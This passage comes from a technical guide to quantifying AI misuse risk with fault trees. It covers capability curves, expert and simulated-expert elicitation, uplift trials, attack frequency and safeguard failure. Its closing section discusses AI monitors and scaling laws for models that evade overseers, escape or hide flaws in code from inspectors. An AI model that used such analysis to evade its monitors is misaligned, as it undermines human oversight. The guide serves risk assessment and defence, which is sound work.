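If the two invented AI events shared as much of their spread as the tanks do, c² would be about 35 and ρ would rise from 0.5 to about 0.68. The probability that both occur would rise from 2.3% to 3.3%. In this case, accounting for θ alone would correct most of the error but still understate the risk by almost a third.

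The people who place the curves are a likely source of shared spread. If the same few experts set m for every step and are too optimistic about one, they may be too optimistic about the others. Ellingwood noticed that the same small group had worked on nearly all the US seismic studies, and warned that some of the agreement among the studies might be illusory.

Data on remaining dependence is hard to find. Budnitz and colleagues had hoped to estimate it from past earthquakes and shaking-table tests, but concluded that neither source was good enough. Most tests had stopped before anything broke, and the few that continued to failure usually tested one item at a time. Tests that run each step of an attack separately have the same weakness.

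The engineers consulted did agree that dependence matters most when each component's chance of failing is between about 5% and 25% or 35%. Below that range, failures tend to come from individual flaws, and above it, the components are likely to fail anyway. The engineers also judged dependence separately for each way of failing. They thought structural failures of two neighbouring fuel tanks that supply emergency generators would be highly dependent, but breaks in the tanks' fuel lines only weakly so.

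### Where AI differs from an earthquake

Seismic hazard curves are very uncertain, even though seismologists can study past earthquakes and map faults. Ellingwood found that the estimated probability of core damage at Limerick ranged over at least three orders of magnitude, mostly because experts disagreed about the hazard. With a single hazard curve, the range shrank to less than one order of magnitude. Capability forecasts for future models rely on a much shorter record. If a model already exists, however, testers can examine it directly, which seismologists can't do with a future earthquake.

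When engineers don't trust the hazard curve, they can leave it out. In a *seismic margin study*, they choose a strong earthquake and check whether the plant could withstand it. The AI equivalent is to report the probability of the top event at several values of θ. In the invented case, that probability is 0.05% at 150, 2.5% at 160 and 25% at 170. Readers who disagree about how capable the next model will be can then weight these probabilities by how likely they think each value of θ is.

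Attackers also differ from earthquakes because they choose both their model and their target. If a group can pick the better of two models whose capabilities are independent draws from the invented distribution, the probability of both events rises from 2.3% to 4.3%, although the average model has not improved. Attackers also look for companies with weak defences, so m should describe the companies they actually attack and will probably be lower than for a company picked at random.

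An earthquake is usually over within minutes, but a model stays available for months and attackers can keep trying. If only luck varies between attempts, twenty attempts at a θ of 150 have a 1% chance of producing at least one success. The chance rises to 40% at 160 and over 99% at 170. The curve for the year is therefore much steeper than the curve for one attempt. Repeated attempts average out the luck in sR but not the analyst's doubt about m, which affects every attempt in the same way.

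Nuclear plants change between earthquakes, but slowly. Ellingwood and Song, in *Impact of Structural Aging on Seismic Risk Assessment of Reinforced Concrete Structures*, estimated that plausible ageing of the concrete would roughly double the probability of core damage. But a wall's strength doesn't depend on how big the next earthquake will be. Defences against AI misuse can change within weeks, often because models have improved. For example, companies may use a new model to find and fix flaws in their own software.

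If defenders respond to capability, m depends on θ. Suppose every ten-point rise in θ leads defenders to make improvements that raise m by five points, with m still 170 when θ is 150. The capability curve becomes half as steep, the implied correlation falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and the probability of both events falls from 2.3% to 0.3%. If the improvements arrive six months after the model does, the original curve applies for those six months. Analysts should therefore state the date and the assumed defences for each capability curve.

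## Estimate the curves from experts, trials and tests

A capability curve needs a probability at several values of θ, but nobody has that data for most steps of an attack. Criminals rarely disclose failed attempts, and attacks that use future models can't be observed yet. Murray and colleagues therefore relied on expert judgement for the cyber models they published in December 2025. Their method is worth following in detail because the experts estimate points on a curve.

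### How SaferAI filled in its cyber models

SaferAI, the organisation where Murray and most of the core team work, first needed capability levels that experts could picture. The team reviewed more than twenty security benchmarks and rejected most, often because they used multiple-choice questions or had a language model mark the answers. It kept Cybench and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them.

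The team ranked the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty and chose five from each for the human experts. Cybench gives the time the fastest human team needed for each task. BountyBench has no such measure, so a language model ranked its tasks in four ways, and the team combined the rankings.

| Capability level | Rank of hardest Cybench task solved (of 42) | Rank of hardest BountyBench task solved (of 47) |
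|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 11 | 16 |
| 3 | 24 | 31 |
| 4 | 34 | 42 |
| 5 | 38 | 47 |

At each level, Murray and colleagues asked the experts to consider a hypothetical model that solves that level's task more than nine times out of ten, can also do the easier tasks, and usually fails at anything harder. They encouraged the experts to infer what else such a model could do. The experts estimated how likely a criminal group with full access to the model would be to succeed at a given step. Each step used one benchmark, for example BountyBench for breaking in and Cybench for encrypting files.

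The team approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on a single scenario, ransomware against small businesses. For each estimate, they gave the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess, then stated how confident they were, from 50% to 100%, that the range contained the true value. Asking in this order is a standard way to reduce overconfidence. The experts first worked alone, then compared their reasoning in an online workshop led by skilled forecasters. Afterwards each gave a second set of estimates, which did not have to match the others'. According to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's own summary of the project, the scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks.

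For the other eight scenarios, the team used *simulated experts*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five invented characters, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and gave estimates at ten capability levels instead of five. The team ran only one round because a second had made little difference in early experiments. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

The team fitted a distribution to each set of answers, treating the best guess as its peak. For probabilities it used the beta distribution, which stays between zero and one. For counts and sums of money it used the PERT distribution, which has a minimum a, a most likely value m and a maximum b, and whose mean is

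μ = (a + 4m + b)/6

These distributions describe an expert's uncertainty about an average, such as the success rate across many attempts, not how much individual attempts vary.

### Place the answers on the capability scale

To use these answers in a tree, the analyst has to convert "the hardest task it can solve" into a value of θ. On the one-parameter curve from item response theory, a 90% chance of success means θ is ln 9 (about 2.2) units above the task's difficulty b. The expert's answer therefore belongs at θ = b + 2.2. Plotting it at b would shift a rising curve too far to the left and overstate the risk from every model.

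The question also implies a sharper limit than the one-parameter curve has. On that curve, a model that passes one task 90% of the time would still pass a task one unit harder 77% of the time.

An agent can solve hard tasks and still fail easier ones. The best published BountyBench result that SaferAI found in late 2025 came from an agent that had solved the 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st easiest tasks, but not the two easiest. SaferAI added up these ranks to get 113. Since the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, it treated the agent as able to do the first fourteen tasks and nothing harder. Fitting θ to all the passes and failures would be better, because it would also show how uncertain the estimate is.

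Claude Sonnet 4.5 had passed 55% of the 37 Cybench tasks that its developer ran. The team treated this as reaching roughly the 20th of 42 tasks. It set both benchmarks to the second of the five human levels, although the second BountyBench task ranks 16th in the published list, slightly beyond what the agent had reached.

Those scores are a year old, and models have improved a great deal since. An analyst should look up current results before using the curves, and should expect the best models to be near or beyond the top Cybench level. Any estimate beyond that level is an extrapolation. SaferAI plans to add other evidence, such as tests on simulated company networks, transcripts of model use and records of real incidents.

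### Why the question has to fix capability

If experts were asked the simpler question of how likely a step is to succeed overall next year, each would have to guess which model attackers will use, and their guesses would differ.

Suppose two experts agree that a step succeeds 10% of the time with a weak model and 60% of the time with a strong one. The first thinks there is a 20% chance that attackers will have the strong model, and the second thinks there is an 80% chance. Their overall estimates for the step are 20% and 50%. The experts disagree only about which model attackers will have, so discussing network security would not settle their disagreement. But a facilitator who saw only the overall estimates would think they disagreed widely about the step itself.

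The error grows when the attack has two such steps. If the analyst gives the two experts equal weight, the model has a 50% chance of being strong, and the probability of completing both steps is 0.5 × 0.6² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 18.5%. Averaging the experts' overall estimates gives 35% per step, and squaring that gives 12%. Squaring each expert's estimate before averaging gives (0.2² + 0.5²)/2 = 14.5%. This is closer to 18.5% because it keeps the difference between the experts, but it still leaves out each expert's own doubt about the model.

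With conditional questions, both experts would have answered 10% and 60%. The analyst can then supply the capability distribution separately and update it when a new model appears, without asking the experts again.

### What sampling one expert at a time preserves

SaferAI's simulation draws all the values in each run from one expert, which preserves the dependence between steps that arises when some experts give higher estimates overall than others. If one expert gives each of two steps a 60% chance at a certain capability level and another gives each 20%, the average chance of completing both is (0.36 + 0.04)/2 = 20%. Choosing an expert separately for each step would give 0.4² = 16%.

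The method loses any correlation between one expert's uncertainties about different steps. Suppose an expert's best guess is 60% for each of two steps, but the expert thinks the true figure could equally likely be 40% for both or 80% for both, depending on how well benchmark skill carries over to real networks. The chance of completing both steps is then (0.16 + 0.64)/2 = 40%. The simulation draws the two steps separately, so it gives 36%. SaferAI acknowledges this limitation but hasn't used copulas to correct it, because they would require more estimates from the experts, and bad estimates could cancel the benefit.

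Simulated experts preserve even less dependence if their outlooks hardly differ. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) reran SaferAI's ransomware questions with other language models. Fritz had also worked on the original cyber models. When one model played different characters, their first-round answers were only 2.4 percentage points apart on average, and the gap shrank to 0.5 points after they exchanged arguments. Answers from different models playing the same character differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterwards. An analyst who simulates experts should therefore use several language models and keep the first-round answers.

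### How far the estimates can be trusted

SaferAI compared its simulated experts with the nine humans on the ransomware scenario. The simulated estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. The simulated estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the cost of an attack, were often lower than the human ones, by as much as 70%. Because the model multiplies these factors, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated one.

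The human experts also disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities. Their disagreement over quantities grew with the difficulty of the benchmark task, while their disagreement over probabilities stayed about the same. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed one. Either way, the estimates for highly capable models, which often contribute most of the risk, depend on the numbers the experts agreed on least.

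Agreement with humans is a fairly weak test of simulated experts, because human panels can disagree widely with each other. In an earlier SaferAI study, two human panels estimated how likely a group would be to develop working malware with models of different capability. Lorenz and Fritz calculate that the panels differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1 was only 5.0 points from one of the panels. Simulated experts are also not always more cautious than human ones. In the rerun of the ransomware questions, Claude Opus 4.1 predicted larger rises in the number of attackers and attempts at high capability than the human experts did, while GPT-5.1 stayed closer to the human estimates.

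Lorenz and Fritz also ran a test with known answers. They hid one AI agent's score on a security benchmark, showed the simulated experts the other agents' scores, and asked them to estimate the missing one. With the two leading models they tested, the average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 points on each of three benchmarks. On one benchmark, the largest errors came when the hidden agent had done better than every agent shown. The simulated experts also gave ranges that were too narrow, containing the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

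These results are good evidence that language models can predict benchmark scores within the range they have seen, but much weaker evidence about attack steps. They also give reason for particular caution at the top of a curve. For now, simulated experts are most useful for a first draft that shows which few curves human experts should spend time on. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe also saw simulated experts as a possible supplement to human ones, because few people know both AI development and a given risk domain well.

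### Ask about the whole harm as well

A commenter on SaferAI's summary suggested that, instead of working step by step, experts who know what a new model can do could estimate the yearly damage directly. Their estimates would account for things the tree omits, such as many attackers adopting a profitable method or companies improving their defences. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that when asked a broad question, each expert may imagine a different scenario without saying so. It also cited older research which found that breaking a question down improves estimates.

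The commenter's best point was that agreement on narrow questions can be misleading. If experts agree about every step but not about the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, and the analyst's diagram doesn't show that disagreement. SaferAI acknowledged that it hadn't yet compared the two methods and said it would like to use direct estimates to calibrate the detailed ones.

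The best comparison for a fault tree is a direct expert estimate of the total probability at a stated capability level θ. The analyst solves the tree at the same θ and compares the two numbers. A large gap means that the tree omits something important, the experts misjudged the total, or the steps are still dependent after θ is fixed.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study, put a direct question of this type to 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. It asked for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert estimated 0.3% as a baseline and 1.5% if language models gained several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test.

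The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, reports that the forecasts were for 2028 and that participants also estimated the risk under various safeguards. If a question specifies both the capability and the safeguards, an analyst can compare the answer with one branch of a tree.

The two medians also illustrate how an overall probability constrains a conditional one. If an expert's 0.3% is an overall forecast for 2028, it already includes the chance that models gain the capabilities. Someone who says 0.3% overall and 1.5% given the capabilities can't consistently think the capabilities are more than 20% likely, because 0.2 × 1.5% is already 0.3%. If the expert instead took the baseline to mean a world without those capabilities, there is no such limit. The wording should make clear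 which one it means. (The medians may also come from different experts, so the check applies to individual answers.)

### A controlled trial gives one point on a curve

An *uplift trial* randomly assigns people to attempt a task with or without an AI model. The success rate without the model estimates the floor of the capability curve, and the success rate with it estimates the curve's height at that model's θ. Randomisation makes it unlikely that the difference between the two rates comes from one group being more skilled. A trial gives much better evidence than an expert's guess, but only at one value of θ.

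In an invented trial with 100 people in each group, 30 succeed without the model and 45 succeed with it. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 28 points. The model probably helps, but the trial can't show whether it helps a little or a lot.

Even a very large trial of one model couldn't determine the slope. Suppose the tested model has a θ of 150 and the true success rates are exactly 30% and 45%. The curve might have already reached a ceiling of 45%, because the remaining failures have nothing to do with AI. Or it might have a ceiling of 95%, a midpoint near 157 and a spread of 10. For a new model at 165, the first curve gives 45% and the second gives about 80%. A second trial with a clearly stronger or weaker model would distinguish these curves better than doubling the size of the first trial.

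For the same reason, a trial that finds no uplift is reassuring only about models up to the tested level. Experts drew curves for initial access that were flat at first, then jumped, and then flattened again, because they thought a model helps little until it can exploit real vulnerabilities. A trial of a model just below the jump would find almost no uplift.

Murray and colleagues point out that trials are expensive and sometimes impossible, since nobody can run a realistic trial of a government's best hackers attacking a defence company. By the time a trial finishes, attackers may have a better model. Volunteers may be less skilled or less motivated than criminals, and in a laboratory no defenders are trying to stop them. Researchers also have to separate out refusals, as in capability tests, or the result will mix uplift with safeguard failure.

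Trials are most useful for correcting curves that experts have already drawn. SaferAI hopes to register predictions before uplift trials begin and then compare them with the results. If the experts predicted 70% for the tested model and the trial found 45%, the analyst should lower the curve at that point, and probably also lower the same experts' curves for similar steps, where they may have made the same mistake. A trial in which each person attempts several steps can also show whether success at one step predicts success at the next when everyone has the same model.

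### Signs of a badly estimated curve

Several of the problems that SaferAI and others found are visible in the numbers, before anyone compares them with real attacks:

- The curve falls although greater capability should help the attacker. SaferAI's simulated experts sometimes gave a lower estimate for a harder benchmark task. They may have judged how closely each task resembled the attack step instead of how capable the model was, or the difficulty ranking may have been wrong. The human experts saw all the tasks together, which may have made their curves smoother than their real beliefs.
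- The curve is completely flat. One human expert gave the same answer at every level for one factor. The analyst should ask whether the expert thinks capability is irrelevant to the step or just couldn't tell the levels apart.
- The estimate for a weak model is far from the figure without AI. One expert gave a number three times lower than the baseline, apparently having overlooked it. In Lorenz and Fritz's rerun, both simulated panels put the ransom below the baseline because the briefing listed a 30% chance of payment next to an average payment of $550,000. Most of the simulated experts multiplied the two, although the question was about the payment alone. Clearer wording largely fixed the problem.
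- The best guess rises but the mean falls. Suppose the most likely damage without AI is $1 million, in a range from $0.4 million to $6 million. The PERT mean is $1.73 million. If an expert raises the most likely figure to $1.2 million for attacks with AI but gives a range of only $0.8 million to $1.6 million, the mean falls to $1.2 million. Narrow ranges of this kind helped to produce SaferAI's odd result that AI reduced the risk in two of its nine scenarios.
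- Experts disagree widely because they have different methods in mind. Estimates for moving between machines varied a lot, and the workshop discussion suggested why. An attacker can exploit a flaw or trick an employee, and a model might help with one long before the other. Splitting the step in two would let each method have its own curve.
- The benchmark has little to do with the step. Several experts found it hard to judge ransom negotiation from a model's hacking skill. One argument in the workshop was that newer training methods can greatly improve a model's technical ability without making it a better writer. If so, the step may need a different θ.

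Reviewers can miss such errors too, especially if they anchor on a finished set of numbers. SaferAI tested one reviewer by falsifying three of twelve baseline probabilities and rewriting the reasons to match. For example, it raised the chance of running malicious code from 50% to 85% and cut the chance of collecting data from 90% to 25%. The reviewer objected to all three false values and suggested 60% for running malicious code. The test was easier than an ordinary review because the reviewer knew that some values might be false, but it takes little effort to repeat with each new reviewer.

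## Make the number of attempts depend on capability

The yearly frequency of the harm depends partly on how many attacks begin. The ransomware example has so far assumed 50 a year whichever model the criminals have, and its capability curves describe only what happens once an attack has begun. A better model may draw in more groups and let each group try more often, so the initiating event needs a curve too.

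### Multiply at each level of capability

Let λ(θ) be the number of attempts per year at capability θ, and P(θ) the probability that an attempt succeeds. The expected number of successful attacks per year is

E[λ(θ)P(θ)]

As before, suppose that all the criminals use one model, which is equally likely to be weak or strong, and that safeguards fail half the time. Now suppose that the strong model also attracts more groups and speeds up their work:

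| | Groups | Attempts per group | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Successful attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 4 | 5 | 20 | 2% | 0.4 |
| Strong model | 8 | 10 | 80 | 12% | 9.6 |
| Average | 6 | 7.5 | 50 | 7% | 5.0 |

The average number of attempts is still 50. Multiplying it by the average chance of success gives 3.5 successful attacks a year instead of 5, because the calculation leaves out the positive covariance between attempts and success. An analyst who also averages the number of groups and the attempts per group separately gets only 45 attempts (6 × 7.5) and about 3.2 successful attacks.

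Very good and very bad years also become more likely. The chance of eight or more successful attacks in a year rises from 12% to 38%, and the chance of none from 18% to 33%. The lower figures assume 50 attempts regardless of the model.

If criminals use a known mixture of models and the analyst has weighted each model by its share of attempts, the analyst should instead multiply the total number of attempts by the weighted average chance of success. The weights already reflect the stronger model's popularity, so letting λ rise with θ as well would count that popularity twice.

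### What raises the number of attempts and what limits it

Murray and colleagues split the frequency of attacks into the number of actors and the number of attempts each one makes, because a model affects the two differently. It can increase the number of actors by giving more people the skill or incentive to attack, and it can increase the number of attempts by making each attack quicker.

The experts in SaferAI's ransomware workshop disagreed about whether a lack of skill is what keeps people out. Some expected newcomers to reuse old, freely available ransomware code. Others thought the harder part was getting accepted by other criminals. LockBit, once the largest ransomware operation, asked its affiliates (the groups that carry out attacks with its software) for a deposit of one bitcoin. An unknown group may also struggle to make a credible threat. The simulated experts raised similar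 doubts, pointing out that AI doesn't supply such a group's roughly $1 million in resources or its criminal contacts.

Attackers who are new to one tree may already be counted in another. To estimate the number of groups without AI, Murray and colleagues started with about 700 affiliates and assumed that 200 of them were groups of about ten people. They estimated that 80 of those target small businesses, that 32 of the 80 both steal and encrypt data, and that 10 of the 32 get in by exploiting software flaws. A model that is good at finding flaws could raise the figure of 10 without adding any new criminals. If the groups that switch to exploiting flaws previously relied on phishing, the analyst should remove their attempts from the phishing tree, or the combined total will be too high.

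Attempts per group should rise if the model takes over slow technical work such as writing exploits. But every extra attack gives the police another chance to catch the group, and requires servers as well as people to check the model's output. Successful attacks also take longer than failed ones. In the baseline calculation, half of all attempts fail after a day's work, a quarter fail after five days, and a quarter take ten days and may succeed. An attempt therefore takes one person 4.25 days on average. If a better model halved the share of one-day failures and doubled the share of ten-day attacks, the average would rise to 6.5 days. The same staff would then make about a third fewer attempts, unless the model also shortened the work.

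For these reasons, λ(θ) probably levels off at high capability, as many of the curves for attack steps do. The analyst should ask experts what would stop λ(θ) from rising.

### The volume estimates from SaferAI

The published ransomware model gives λ at three levels of capability. These are the most likely values, with the two AI columns again from simulated experts:

| | No useful AI | Best AI of late 2025 | Benchmarks saturated |
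|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Attempts per year (from unrounded values) | 2,000 | 2,580 | 4,420 |
| Chance of completing all nine steps | 6.4% | 11.0% | 14.1% |

The number of groups rises by about 80% from no AI to saturated benchmarks, while the attempts per group rise by only 25%. If the three capability levels are equally likely, multiplying the average number of attempts by the average chance of success underestimates the expected number of successes by about 9%. The error is small because, as before, none of the factors rises steeply.

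Of the nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues found the largest volume uplift in two that need few resources, at both the late-2025 level and saturation. In one, an amateur uses phishing to redirect a company's invoice payments. In the other, one to three people buy stolen passwords, copy a company's data and threaten to publish it. The result fits the idea that AI adds the most attempts where skill is the main obstacle, although the team found no clear link between how capable the attackers already were and how much AI raised the total risk.

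Attempts per actor were not the largest contributor to the change in risk in any scenario. The simulated experts gave the reasons above, mainly the risk of detection and the lack of infrastructure. In the espionage scenario, the number of attacks even fell with the AI of late 2025, probably in part because the simulated experts gave overly narrow ranges.

In the estimates, more groups attacked small businesses as AI improved, but the number attacking large ones changed little, so each kind of target needs its own λ(θ). If nobody attacks a certain kind of target today, a percentage increase would still give zero, so the analyst has to estimate the number of attempts directly. Murray and colleagues describe this as a different and harder problem.

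To keep the calculations manageable, Murray and colleagues left out the link between the number of actors and the overall chance of success. But the experts estimated both factors at the same benchmark levels, and both tend to rise from one level to the next, so the models leave out only the link within a level.

For example, suppose that at a given capability θ, the chance of success is equally likely to be 5% or 15%. Criminals see how well the attacks work and make 100 attempts a year if the chance is 5% and 300 if it is 15%. The expected number of successful attacks is 25 a year (the average of 5 and 45), but multiplying the average number of attempts (200) by the average chance of success (10%) gives 20, even though capability is fixed. The extra attempts may also take months to appear, since criminals first have to find out that the attacks are working.

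### Accidents depend on how much people use AI

When a coding assistant deletes customer records by mistake, nobody has attempted to cause harm, so the initiating event is ordinary use. Here λ depends on how many people use the assistant, how much each of them uses it, and how much of that work it does without supervision. All three may rise with capability because people give more work to a tool that does it well.

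But the chance of a mistake usually falls as capability rises, so multiplying averages overstates the risk here. Suppose a weak assistant does 1 million unsupervised tasks a year and deletes records in 5 of every 100,000, while a strong one does 4 million and deletes records in 1 of every 100,000. The weak assistant causes 50 accidents a year and the strong one 40. If we are equally likely to have either one, the average is 45, but multiplying the average number of tasks by the average error rate gives 75. Although the strong assistant is five times safer per task, accidents fall by only a fifth. Users can reduce the total further by moving to safer assistants, or by taking permissions away from one that has caused accidents.

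Most measurements of such use come from Anthropic's records of its coding assistant, Claude Code. In a study of sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic reported that users averaged 20 hours a week with it. The share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with activity from any coding agent had more than doubled since late 2025.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median stayed at about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. A fault tree of accidents during long runs should use the upper end of this distribution, because typical runs provide almost no information about it.

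New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Many of them were evidently still watching, so an analyst shouldn't count every hour of automatically approved work as unsupervised.

The growth in long runs was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that capability was not the only cause, and suggests that users were also becoming more trusting, trying more ambitious tasks and benefiting from improvements to the product. It concludes that models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them. If so, unsupervised use could keep growing even if capability did not improve, and λ should depend on the date as well as on θ.

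### Attack counts and what they measure

Evidence on attackers is less direct. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, leaving out bans with too little detail to study. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* reports that the analysis recorded 13,873 actions, or about 17 per account. Neither number is a count of attacks, since a group can hold several accounts and one attack can involve many actions. The number of bans also rises when Anthropic gets better at detecting malicious users.

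The study is more useful as evidence about who can attack. Anthropic concluded that high-risk actors no longer differ from low-risk ones in technical skill, but in orchestration, which is roughly how well they coordinate the work. This supports the idea that a lack of skill now stops fewer people from attacking.

Broader figures come from security companies and surveys, and they are better treated as estimates:

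- Palmer (2026), in *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike*, reports that AI-enabled attacks nearly doubled in a year, according to the security company CrowdStrike. Such a figure depends on which attacks the company sees and whether it can tell that AI played a part.
- Anadolu Ajansı's *Yapay zeka destekli siber saldırılar 2026'da küresel çapta yüzde 56 arttı* (2026), a Turkish news agency's report from December, puts the worldwide increase for 2026 at 56%.
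- CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* describes a survey in which 84% of ransomware victims said that the criminals had used AI. Victims often have to guess, and the survey gives a share of attacks, from which nobody can work out whether the number of attacks rose.

The number of AI-enabled attacks can rise while the total number of attacks stays the same. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, and the number in which they use AI grows from 200 to 400. AI-enabled attacks have doubled, but λ is still 1,000. The attempts may succeed more often, but that would raise P. *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (THE Journal, 2026) covers research from around the Black Hat security conference in August. The research found that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks but not replacing familiar methods. Existing criminals adopting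 AI would produce much the same pattern.

Even a real increase in attempts could have causes other than capability, such as lower prices, easier tools or criminals copying each other. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, all but one of the cases involved the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than its more capable Fable and Mythos classes. The cases suggest that much misuse relies on models well below the frontier, although criminals with access to the best models may have avoided detection.

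Current counts are therefore most useful for setting λ at today's capability, and they provide little evidence about its slope, which is how much λ changes as capability increases. A sudden rise in attempts soon after a model's release, limited to the kinds of attack the model helps with, would be better evidence of a slope than steady growth over a year. Until someone finds such a rise, estimates of the slope have to come mostly from experts.

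### Choose a unit and count each step once

λ and P must refer to the same unit. An attempt is usually the best unit for attacks on particular targets. If the analyst counts users or criminal groups instead, P becomes the chance that a group succeeds at least once in the year. It then already includes the number of attempts, which must not appear in λ again.

The natural unit for accidents during long runs is an hour of unsupervised work, but a better model does more in an hour. If the chance of an accident per task halves while the number of tasks per hour triples, the chance per hour rises by 50%. The analyst therefore needs a curve for hourly risk that is separate from the one for risk per task.

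It is easy to count phishing attempts in the wrong unit. In one of SaferAI's scenarios, criminals send hundreds or thousands of emails in a campaign, and an attack on a particular company begins only when someone there clicks. Suppose ten campaigns a year each produce ten clicks, and 5% of clicks lead to a theft. That makes 100 clicks and five thefts a year. An analyst who applies the 5% to campaigns instead of clicks gets half a theft a year.

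An analyst can mistakenly count preparation twice, once in λ and once in P. Suppose criminals plan 100 attacks a year, and AI raises the share they manage to prepare for from 40% to 80%, so the number they launch doubles from 40 to 80. If the analyst uses launched attacks as λ but also keeps preparation in the tree as a step with probability 0.4 or 0.8, the tree gives 16 prepared attacks without AI and 64 with it. Both numbers are too low, and the increase is fourfold instead of twofold.

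Murray and colleagues avoid this in some of their models by setting the probability of the preparation steps to 100%. If a group can't prepare at all, it makes fewer attempts. If AI helps it prepare better, for example by choosing more vulnerable targets, they include the improvement in the probabilities of the later steps. In their ransomware model, an attempt begins only once the group has chosen a vulnerable system and tries to get in.

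A count of attacks that criminals launched with a model's help already leaves out the criminals who gave up because the model refused. Multiplying that count by the probability of safeguard failure would subtract them twice. In the ransomware tree, λ therefore has to include everyone who asks the model for help.

Incident records usually cover successful attacks, so they give an estimate of λP rather than λ. Ten known successes could mean 200 attempts with a 5% chance each or 100 attempts with a 10% chance. An analyst who estimates λ by dividing the number of incidents by P must keep the two values together. If an expert later raises P from 5% to 10% and λ stays at 200, the estimated harm doubles, although the records still contain ten attacks.

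## Model safeguards that capability strengthens or weakens

The number of attempts includes everyone who asks the model for help, even those whose requests the safeguards block. The ransomware example has so far assumed a 50% chance that safeguards fail, whatever the model. In practice that chance varies between models, and greater capability could raise or lower it. The direction is an empirical question, and it determines whether multiplying average probabilities understates or overstates the risk.

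### The sign of the curve

In an invented case, θ is equally likely to be low or high. A more capable model makes attacks more likely to succeed but is also better at recognising harmful requests:

| | Low θ | High θ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack succeeds, given the model's help | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Safeguard failure | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.02 | 0.025 | 0.0225 |

The true joint probability is 0.0225. Multiplying the two averages gives 0.3 × 0.125 = 0.0375, which is two-thirds too high, because the model most able to help an attacker is also the least likely to do so.

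Suppose instead that the probability of safeguard failure rises from 0.05 to 0.2. The averages are the same, so their product is still 0.0375, which now understates the true probability of (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.2)/2 = 0.0525.

A more capable model can be less safe overall even when its safeguards fail less often. In the table, the joint probability rises from 2% to 2.5% because attacks become five times as likely to succeed, while safeguards become a quarter as likely to fail.

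### The attacker's model, the protected model and the monitor

Up to three AI models can affect whether a safeguard fails. The *protected model* is the one the attacker wants help from. The attacker may use another model to prepare requests, and the developer may use a third, the *monitor*, to check what the protected model reads and writes. Safeguards should fail more often if only the attacker's model improves, and less often if only the monitor does. A more capable protected model may understand requests better, but it may also produce work that an older monitor can't follow.

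One θ is enough if the models improve together. Otherwise the tree needs at least two. Suppose the attacker's tools and the monitor can each be weak or strong, and that all four combinations are equally likely. Safeguards fail 5% of the time, or 40% of the time if the attacker's tools are strong and the monitor is weak:

| Attacker's tools | Monitor | Attack succeeds | Safeguard failure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
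| Weak | Weak | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Weak | Strong | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Strong | Strong | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Strong | Weak | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The average is about 0.059, and 85% of it comes from the last row. If the developer always upgraded the monitor at the same time as attackers got better tools, the average would be only 0.015. Attackers' tools and monitors would be just as good on average as before, but the tools would never get ahead of the monitor.

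In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) found in automated tests that the capability gap between the attacker and the protected model was a better predictor of whether safeguards held than the attacker's capability alone. The exceptions were a few older models with unusually heavy safety training.

A similar formula describes oversight, where one AI checks another that may be trying to evade it. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, gave each model one score as an overseer, G, and another as an evader, H, on the scale that chess players use for ratings. The probability that the overseer wins is

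P = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

The overseer's chance of winning follows the one-parameter curve from item response theory, on a different scale and with the evader's score in place of the task's difficulty, so it again depends only on the gap between the two scores. An overseer 400 points behind wins 9% of the time.

However, the two scores may not rise equally as both models become more generally capable. Engels and colleagues assume that a score stays flat until a model is capable enough to attempt the task, then rises in a straight line, and flattens again once the model has mastered it. They fitted this pattern to four games. In a debate before an AI judge, the judge's score rose with general capability while the debaters' stayed flat. The overseer also gained more in a simulated escape attempt and in Mafia, a party game about hidden identities. In a game where one model hides a flaw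 in code and another inspects the code, the model hiding the flaw gained more.

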